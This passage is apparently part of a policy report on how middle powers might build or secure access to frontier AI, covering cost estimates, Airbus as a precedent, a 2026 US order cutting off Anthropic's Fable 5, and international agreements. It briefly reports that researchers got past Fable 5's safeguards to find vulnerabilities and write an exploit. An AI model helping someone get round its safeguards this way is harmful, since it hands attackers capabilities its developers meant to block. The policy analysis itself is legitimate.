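Training a frontier model from scratch would cost far more than projects such as Latam-GPT and SEA-LION, but its owners would not lose it if a foreign supplier withdrew. Middle powers are countries, other than the United States and China, with significant economic or diplomatic weight. Some researchers think a group of them could build such a model together. In a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including Bengio and Negele, make the most optimistic case for this.

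### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without frontier models risk being cut off, having their data copied or facing higher prices if they rely on American or Chinese suppliers, but that their companies and armed forces will fall behind if they don't use those models. These countries could adopt open-weight models or back a national AI company, but the researchers expect both to trail the frontier.

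Their economic argument is that partners can share the fixed cost of training. From past trends, they project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several a year.

The partners would pool their computers first. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 79,000 in the other six G7 countries. Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU gigafactories to add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The gigafactories are now due in 2028, and von der Leyen said in November 2026 that the EU was mobilising around €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b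 tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

The partners would also share data. Most training text is public, but developers also pay experts, such as doctors and engineers, to write and correct answers. The partnership could pay for this work once and use the results in every member country. Companies might license their private data in return for early access to the model.

Finally, the partnership would bet on selected technical approaches instead of matching American spending. It would run many small experiments and a few large training runs, focused on reasoning and reliability. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. But the low prices quoted for Chinese models usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. A rich American developer could also test the same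 new ideas on more chips. This research is reasonable, but a government could not count on it to produce a frontier model by a given date.

### What the figure of 87 researchers counts

The blueprint claims that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties outside the United States and China. It uses the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025, and counts anyone who worked outside those two countries or originally came from elsewhere.

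A French-born scientist who has spent twenty years in California therefore counts, and so does an American working in London. Someone from India or Iran counts too, whether or not that country would join the partnership. The blueprint gives no separate totals for birthplace and workplace, so readers cannot tell how many of the 87 would have to move. A shorter version of the argument on an OECD website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, says countries outside the United States and China have "a majority of the world's top researchers". The figure does not support that, because it includes people who left those countries long ago.

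Citations also build up over a career, so they favour researchers who wrote influential older papers over engineers who know how to keep 100,000 processors working on one model. Frontier developers keep much of that engineering knowledge secret. The figure of 87 shows that many leading scientists have a personal connection to a possible member, but whether they would come back would depend on the pay, the computing power and who was in charge.

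### What $500 billion would buy

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the whole project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He made the estimate after the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. The table reconstructs the total from the amounts in the essay.

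| Item | Billions of dollars over four years | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, needing 5 to 6 gigawatts of power |
| Political support | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and help for people whom the project harms |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they would give up |
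| Existing AI companies | 25 | Teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Temporary computing | 25 | Rented processors and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Electricity and grid | 13 | Power bills, new generation and grid improvements |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding help for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Chips and data centres make up more than half of the total, so an error there would change it most. Leicht assumed the project would need about as much computing power as one major American developer has already scheduled, reasoning that it would serve fewer customers but run more experiments. Leicht, who does not claim expertise in data centres, warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot". Needing a quarter fewer chips would save the project about $70 billion, more than the entire staff bill.

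The $80 billion for political support is the hardest figure to check because it isn't based on a unit price or a number of recipients. Leicht also considers domestic opposition the biggest uncertainty in the plan. Voters may not want to pay for a technology they fear will take their jobs, and nobody knows what would change their minds.

Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated $5 to $8 million a year each, they would cost only $3 to $4.8 billion over four years. The electricity budget looks low. Running 5.5 gigawatts for a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour would cost $2.9 billion, nearly all of the $3 billion Leicht allows for power. Neither error changes the total much.

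The costs would also continue after four years. Leicht expects a new frontier model to stay competitive for about three months, and then the project would need another one and probably more subsidies. In return, the governments would own the company and could sell shares if it succeeded.

Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would have reached $600 billion by December 2026 and would reach $700 billion by mid-2027, around when EFAI hopes to open. The rate is a rule of thumb, but a rising price is plausible because the American developers keep adding chips.

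The next table compares annual sums. It spreads Leicht's original $500 billion evenly over four years. Libnanews reports resources of more than €1 billion for EFAI's first phase, which the table spreads over an assumed five years.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| EFAI's announced resources | about 0.2 |
| Leicht's middle-power project | about 125 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 capital spending | 720–740 |

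EFAI would need more than 500 times its announced resources to match Leicht's budget. The company figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which calculates that the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than Leicht's total for four years. But a government project would not have to match that spending, because these companies build data centres to serve billions of users, and Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment.

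Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of infrastructure at "tens of billions", far less than Leicht's estimate. They priced individual training runs and clusters, whereas Leicht priced an organisation that could keep producing frontier models. Leicht's scale is more realistic for that purpose, and Abecassis and colleagues note in their own blueprint that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced spending of more than $100 billion a year.

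### Two designs led by the United States

The middle powers could avoid some of this cost by joining the United States instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. That programme places allies in three tiers, which determine how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get the aircraft.

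The partners would start with one pilot cluster and one frontier training run. They would buy the next generation of chips in advance because companies would already have ordered the current one. If the pilot worked, they would expand it and eventually absorb competing private and national projects. The computers would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them.

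Belfield compares this design with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding misuse and avoiding a race. It ranks second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgement. Ranking last on feasibility is a serious weakness for a project that needs several governments to agree.

Allies would get access but little control. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, who could object or leave. The United States could also expel an ally, as it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish companies were making parts for the jet.

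*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a design that gives allies firmer rights. The design borrows from Intelsat, an international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join.

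The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and investors, but companies would get no votes.

Most questions would need only a simple majority of votes, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, whether to release its parameters and what values it should follow. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a major decision.

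The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and only the count of founders would restrain it. A treaty would need to settle how company shares affect the total before anyone bought them.

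Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half of the computers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. Countries in good standing could buy restricted access to its models and would receive a share of the profits, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. A small state in good standing would get little from the shares. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally between countries, so if 185 qualified, each would receive about 0.03 per cent of the project, plus a share based on population. The design also promises such a state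 protection from having AI used against its sovereignty, which could be worth more than the shares.

Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. The plan's main advantage over an independent middle-power project is that the United States, which has most of the chips, would take part. It therefore depends on the American government being willing to accept foreign vetoes and kill switches.

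### What Airbus cost and how long it took

Abecassis and colleagues cite the aircraft maker Airbus as a precedent, and Leicht wants to copy its ownership model, in which governments take the early risk and own what results. Gellman Research Associates' *An Economic and Financial Review of Airbus Industrie* (1990), a study for the US Commerce Department, found that France, West Germany and Britain had paid out $8.2 billion to support Airbus. The support they had committed would have been worth $25.9 billion at commercial interest rates. Governments had provided almost 75 per cent of development funds, and the researchers thought full repayment unlikely.

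The United States was in a trade dispute with Europe over these subsidies, so it had an interest in a high figure. It later cited a World Trade Organization finding of about $15 billion in government loans for new aircraft over four decades, in USTR's *Fighting Unfair Trade Practices, Winning at the WTO* (2010). Europe replied that Airbus had repaid more than €7 billion, 40 per cent more than it had received since 1992, according to Flight International. The loans had exceeded $22 billion by 2018, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. Without adjusting for inflation, $22 billion would pay for about two months of Leicht's project.

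Airbus divided its work partly by fair return, the principle that each member of a joint project should get contracts or jobs in proportion to what it paid. In 1990 the French and German partners each owned 37.9 per cent, the British partner 20 per cent and the Spanish partner 4.2 per cent. Each financed the work done in its own country, and a country that invested more in a particular aircraft could expect more of the work on it. French factories made the cockpit, British factories the wings, German factories sections of the fuselage and Spanish factories the horizontal tail, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025).

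Airbus could divide its work among countries because factories can build the parts of an aircraft separately. *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)* notes that the economist François Chesnais listed this among the conditions for such partnerships. An AI model is much harder to divide. Partners can share out data centres, expert labelling and safety tests, but one team has to control the training run. If every government demanded researchers in its own capital in return for its funding, that team would be broken up.

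Airbus did not always follow fair return. Roger Béteille, who led the first aircraft programme, chose a cheaper American engine over one from Rolls-Royce. Britain left the project in 1969 and returned ten years later. Works in Progress attributes its departure to the engine decision, while the academic history emphasises the cost of Concorde and hopes for a rival British aircraft. An AI project would need leaders with similar freedom to buy the best chips or hire outside the member states.

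Airbus took decades to succeed. The governments signed their first agreement in 1967, and the A300 carried its first passengers in 1974. An order from Eastern Airlines in 1978 opened the American market, but Airbus still reported losses of about $1 billion on sales of $9.3 billion between 1980 and 1984. American Compass dates its first operating profit to 1990, while Works in Progress dates profitability to the mid-1990s.

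An AI project that took as long would have less time to recover its costs, because models become outdated much faster than aircraft. Airlines still buy updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, but a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Works in Progress argues that governments are better at supporting companies in established industries where technology changes slowly. Unidata, a French, Dutch and German attempt to compete with IBM in computers, collapsed within two years.

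If AGI arrives around 2050, middle powers would have time to follow a timetable like Airbus's. But if it arrives as soon as Lifland and colleagues expect, even the seven years from the first Airbus agreement to the first passenger flight would be far too long.

### Could the project survive its obstacles?

**Cost.** Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, which would have to spend about 0.5 per cent of their combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion each year. Leicht points out that governments spent comparable sums to shield their economies from Covid-19 and high energy prices, so the project is affordable if they see it as an emergency. But European governments' small pledges to the EU's gigafactories suggest they do not yet see it that way. Estonia's share by GDP would be around $235 million a year, compared with less than €1 million for the hypothetical Nordic-Baltic testing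 centre. The $235 million would not be available for testers, teachers or displaced workers.

Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, but only if things go well. Governments would first have to negotiate the treaty, which would delay the launch. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that fell short would train staff, collect data and give governments experience with advanced AI.

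Leicht rejects this defence. If America restricts its best models, a project that stays months behind will not replace them, and if America keeps selling them, buying access is cheaper. This is a strong argument against spending $500 billion and settling for second place. EFAI and LUMI-AI can provide trained staff and experience for much less, and open-weight models already provide older capabilities for free. The blueprint estimates that open models generally lag the frontier by more than six months, though it puts some about three months behind in certain abilities.

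But Leicht may underrate the value of a model slightly behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues warn that governments could stop the release of open-weight models once they become dangerous enough. A hospital system that no longer received updates to American or open-weight models would benefit from a model six months behind.

**American retaliation.** The project would need about 3 million Nvidia chips, and the US government could block their export. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The researchers in Leicht's plan would also need American coding agents until they had built their own. The US government could also impose tariffs or threaten to reduce military cooperation, so Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part. Belfield likewise considered an allied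 project without the United States a second-best option, because East Asian countries depend on America for defence against China.

Leicht's answer is supply-chain leverage, the bargaining power from controlling an input that AI developers cannot easily replace. If America blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold chipmaking machines and materials, in the hope that Nvidia would lobby Washington to back down. Leicht calls this "a highly risky bet", partly because it would use up leverage that the same countries could use to bargain for access to American models. It would also fail if one important member made a separate deal. To discourage that, members would hand over most of their money and computing power at the start, with no right to take them back. But a government that feared American pressure would find it harder to sign such a commitment.

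Access to chips is a more serious obstacle than cost. Middle powers can borrow money without American permission, but for now they need that permission to get 3 million leading chips.

A new frontier developer could push the existing ones to move faster and take fewer precautions. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible public project would instead attract scientists who dislike secretive companies, so that rivals would have to improve their own safety to keep their researchers. They offer little evidence that this would outweigh the pressure to release models quickly. Leicht's plan depends on recruiting people who know other developers' secrets, and its budget has no separate item for safety research.

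Belfield and Forethought deal better with competing projects, because their designs would absorb them or ban frontier training outside the partnership. Forethought even suggests that allies could threaten to build their own AGI and "cut corners and race faster" to make the US share control, a threat that works only if another competitor would be dangerous.

The danger would grow with the project's success. A laboratory that stayed well behind would put little pressure on American and Chinese developers, but if it caught up, any pause would also need its agreement. The founders could reduce that risk by writing a treaty that required the project to let outsiders test each model before release and to join any pause that the United States and China had both accepted and could verify.

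## How can countries that rely on foreign AI keep their access?

Most countries will never own part of a frontier model, even through a joint project, so they will have to use a foreign company's model. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could quickly cut off their access.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had let about 50 organisations try Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. They soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. In early June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)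 reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to get access too.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans.

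The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. Undersecretary Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before members of Congress. According to S&P Global, Kessler said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

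Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the Commerce Department gave for barring every foreigner from an AI model. One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these powers this way, and it had previously advised companies three times that using software through the cloud was not an export.

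A person who sends Fable a question never sees the model's code or parameters, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "exports" anything by answering. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the government will reply that a rival could copy the model by training another model on its answers (distillation). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether such access is an export.

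Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that its foreign partners were still waiting when the order ended. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power, but made no similar promises to allied governments.

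The order may not have cut foreign users off completely. It named Mythos 5, not the older Mythos Preview that the 150 organisations were due to receive, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available.

OpenAI's customers faced a shorter delay. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, each approved by the US government, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this limit and that the company didn't want it to become the long-term default. It launched the model publicly on 9 July. In the last few days of June, most foreign companies could therefore use neither developer's newest model, though they could still use the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Buying from two American companies had not protected them, because both answered to the same government.

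Access to the strongest models remains selective. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to new American models the same month.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country loses if it is cut off from foreign AI depends on what else it can use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out four scenarios based on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

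In the scenario the researchers call Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead. One or a few companies would have systems that rivals could not copy, and the US government would have the motive and the means to restrict access to them. The researchers think the best strategy for some countries would be to control something American developers need, so that the US government would hesitate to cut those countries off.

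The two variables also suggest what to do in the other three scenarios. If progress is slow but the gap is large, which seems to be the Tiered Access scenario, governments have time to negotiate over who may use which model. A country should try to qualify for a high tier by having secure buildings and vetted staff. If progress is fast and the gap is small (Transform or Die), nearly everyone can get powerful AI cheaply, including criminals. The main danger is then adapting too slowly, so governments should spend on retraining, cyber defence and processors to run the models. If progress is slow and the gap is small (Adopt for Advantage), countries gain most by using ordinary AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that this is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

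The table applies the four scenarios to Estonia, a small state that controls little of what AI developers need, and to South Korea, a leading maker of the memory chips that AI processors depend on.

| Scenario | Estonia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Bargain through the EU or with its neighbours | Offer a reliable supply of memory chips in return for written access terms |
| Tiered Access | Get a few essential users approved, such as cyber defenders and large hospitals | Seek the same tier as American companies for its industry and armed forces |
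| Transform or Die | Move services to cheap models quickly, and pay for retraining and cyber defence | Put AI into factories quickly, and sell memory to many developers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Expand AI Leap as the evidence on learning comes in | Use its industrial data and its own models, since chips bring less bargaining power |

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones. That is useful advice for South Korea, but a small state can rarely create this leverage within a few years. Singapore has gained influence differently, by hosting research centres for Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The Atlas Institute (2025) cautions that few countries could copy this, because Singapore's wealth and position are exceptional.

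A government may also be in more than one of the four worlds at once, because the gap differs from task to task. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the single exploit in Amazon's report. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A tax office that uses AI to summarise letters could replace its supplier in a week, while an electricity company that uses Mythos to search its control software for flaws might have no substitute.

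### How to secure access, and what could go wrong

Countries with supply-chain leverage can bargain most directly with Washington. Europe, Japan and South Korea make the machines, lenses, wafers and memory that American chip companies need. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* argued in early 2025 that ordinary trade ties would not be enough once governments began to restrict AI for security reasons. Chatham House advises countries with industrial strengths to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

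But this leverage acts slowly. The US government cut off Fable in one evening, whereas a ban on selling chipmaking machines would take months to hurt American developers, because it would stop new chips from arriving but leave the ones in their data centres running. American export rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so the US government could try to stop a supplier from selling elsewhere. The threat is also weak if another country is willing to fill the orders.

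**Hosting data centres** gives a developer land, electricity and permits in exchange for a promise of access. Forethought points out that the developer also gains because computers abroad strengthen its position against its own government. The main weakness is that the developer's government can still cut off users by nationality, as the June order did. A Norwegian would have lost Fable even if the model had been running in Norway. The host government could seize the building, but it would then have processors without updates or engineers, and perhaps without the model. Data centres can also be attacked. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Iranian drones hitting Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

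Contracts with AI companies are the cheapest option and the only one that a single hospital can arrange. But they fail when the supplier's government forbids the service, because a company will normally obey its own country's law over a foreign customer's contract. Informal government pressure can also be enough to interrupt a service. According to Gupta, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone after the White House asked it to.

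A contract can still make a cut-off less damaging if it requires the developer to give whatever notice the law allows, keep an older model running, and return the customer's data in a form that other software can read. Customers also need to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every tool that calls a restricted model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically. A hospital that had done this before 12 June could have moved its scheduling software to Opus 4.8 the same night.

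Forethought suggests that countries use a developer's models widely and buy its shares, so that a cut-off would be more costly for the developer. Wide use did not prevent the June order, although Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. It may have helped to shorten the outage, but the published reasons for lifting the order concern security. Shares give an investor a say in the company but not in American export policy.

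No foreign government can remotely switch off an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Europeans could run the Swiss model Apertus, for example, even if Washington cut off access to American models. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* adds that a group of countries able to switch to open models would get better terms from American suppliers, because its threat to leave would be credible. The fallback fails for tasks where the most advanced models have a large advantage over open ones. It could also lose value if developers stopped releasing their strongest models openly or prevented others from distilling them. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a regulator may not accept one in a power station. A country also needs processors to run the fallback and staff who have practised switching to it.

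Countries that buy AI together form one large customer, which a developer cannot easily ignore. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on everything from roads to software, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If 1 per cent of that went to AI suppliers that met common conditions, they would receive €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for all the EU's planned AI gigafactories. The paper also recommends that governments buy and store advanced chips together, which would help if a supplier stopped selling them but not if a developer withdrew a model.

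A buyers' group falls apart if its largest members sign separate deals. World trade rules limit how far public bodies may favour particular suppliers, with exceptions for security. Because the group bargains with companies, it has only indirect influence on the government that issues the export order.

### Pax Silica

Countries could instead ask the United States to guarantee their access. The natural place to ask is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing for AI. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June after France dropped its initial opposition.

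In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity under this initiative. According to A News, the partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign a week later. The signatories want to rely less on any single source of supplies. They also want to protect sensitive technology and the infrastructure behind AI, such as energy, transport and digital networks. They agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation and security.

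None of the reported terms guarantees access to American models. Membership in the initiative did not protect Japan and South Korea in June, when their citizens lost access to Fable along with everyone else. The working group on adoption would be a reasonable place for members to ask for advance notice of restrictions, exemptions for hospitals and cyber defenders, and a deadline for reviewing each order. Ideally, they would ask before promising the United States everything it wants from their chip industries.

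Membership may also limit a country's other options. In August Reuters reported that a draft State Department letter warned countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. The immediate target was probably China's World AI Cooperation Organization, since Kazakhstan had joined both. But the draft doesn't mention China by name, and Brookings worries that Washington could use the same wording against a purely European and Asian project.

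### Threaten to leave, or spread the risk?

Forethought and Brookings agree that middle powers should not try to match the United States and China across all of AI, but they disagree about how these countries should use the strengths they have.

In a post written before the June cut-off, Forethought assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence first. It advises middle powers to help the United States compete with China and to insist in return on access on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, it says, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, but sees no alternative to it except depending on American goodwill.

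Access might be enough to keep these countries prosperous, because a business also needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and a trusted brand to make money from AI, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI developers compete on price, the businesses that have them could keep much of the gain. The argument fails if the developers stop competing or their government restricts them all at once.

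When access is no longer enough, Forethought also proposes that middle powers demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. To be binding, this restriction would have to survive retraining, new laws and even an order to destroy the superintelligence's computers, so Americans would have to give up some control over it permanently. Forethought concedes that Americans might find this "insane" and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

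Brookings would give Europe, Japan and South Korea more choices and not have them use their chip industries as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. They would keep buying American AI but make sure they could move their data and software elsewhere, hold open-weight models in reserve, and build their own systems for factories, hospitals and power grids. A possible starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry. Brookings expects the United States to put pressure on them even over this milder plan, for example through chip licences or security relationships.

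The better choice depends partly on which Carnegie scenario comes true. Brookings' plan suits a world with a small gap, where a country that loses one supplier can find another that is nearly as good. It would work poorly in Chokepoint World. Noetra doesn't expect its robotics model until around 2030, and its planned 27,500 processors will come from Nvidia, so they remain exposed to American export rules. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national schemes can provide only tens of billions.

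Forethought's plan takes Chokepoint World seriously, but its central threat, that Japan and South Korea would sell China their best chip technology, may not be believable. Both countries rely on American forces for protection against China and its ally North Korea, so the sale would endanger the security they were trying to preserve. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that staying loyal to the United States is also risky, because Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

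Brookings' approach is therefore safer to start now, and small states can use its inexpensive parts. Estonia cannot pressure the United States by threatening to sell to China, but it can test an open-weight model as a fallback and buy jointly with its neighbours. The larger chip suppliers should also ask for access guarantees in each new agreement with the United States, which they can do without making threats.

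### Who funds this work

Governments and companies pay mainly for building AI. For instance, a Japanese government agency selected Noetra, and 44 companies and other organisations have invested in it. Foundations pay for some of the research on what these countries should do. The largest dedicated programme described here is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that it runs with Macroscopic Ventures.

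Astralis expects to give out about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It invited researchers, writers, builders and meeting organisers to apply by 23 October 2026, and planned to decide within eight weeks of that date. The money is for making governments aware of what is at stake, building leverage, using that leverage to make AI safer, helping the United States and China to coordinate, and bringing more people into the field.

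The programme's six advisers include Bengio, Leicht and Negele, who have all written or co-written plans for middle powers. They know the subject well, but if Astralis wants those plans properly tested, it will need to fund people who disagree with them. Small states could also miss out. Singapore is on the foundation's list of example countries, but Estonia and its Baltic neighbours appear only as part of the EU. A study of what they should do when a supplier cuts them off would cost far less than one of the larger grants.

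## What have states promised each other, and why is agreement hard?

Only governments can give lasting guarantees of access to foreign AI, because they can override a company's contracts. Governments must also agree on common testing rules and any duty to warn neighbouring countries about an accident. They signed several joint texts on AI in 2026, but most of what they promised is voluntary. Neither the United States nor China signed the two texts that deal most directly with frontier models.

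### What the 2026 texts contain

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with its scientific panel. Governments first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. They compare policies and discuss cooperation alongside companies and researchers, and the chairs then summarise the discussion. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Any UN member can attend without making commitments, which helps explain why the meeting could include them all.

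Later that month, China and its partners founded a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Hardly any government would object to those aims, so WAICO's influence will depend on how much money it has and what it does for its members.

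The table shows whether each text sets a duty, a deadline, a budget and a way to check compliance. It leaves out the Kyoto Vision of October 2026, which is about science.

| Text | Duty | Deadline | Budget | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July | None, governments only discuss | None, apart from the next meeting in 2027 | No fund for national preparation | None |
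| WAICO agreement, July | General cooperation, no specific duty reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Finnish-Norwegian Call, September | None that binds, but demands on companies and governments | None | None | None yet, but leaders want to explore a body that could verify |
| Paris Call, November | Voluntary promises by governments and companies | None | None | Support for outside evaluation of models, but nobody named to check the promises |

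### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began telephoning other leaders in September 2026, after AI researchers and executives had warned about the speed of development. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), governments would have stepped in. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their joint appeal on 21 September. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

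- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

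The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. None of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring it.

Twenty-two leaders signed first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, all but Sweden and Lithuania were on the first list. Nine more countries joined soon after, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

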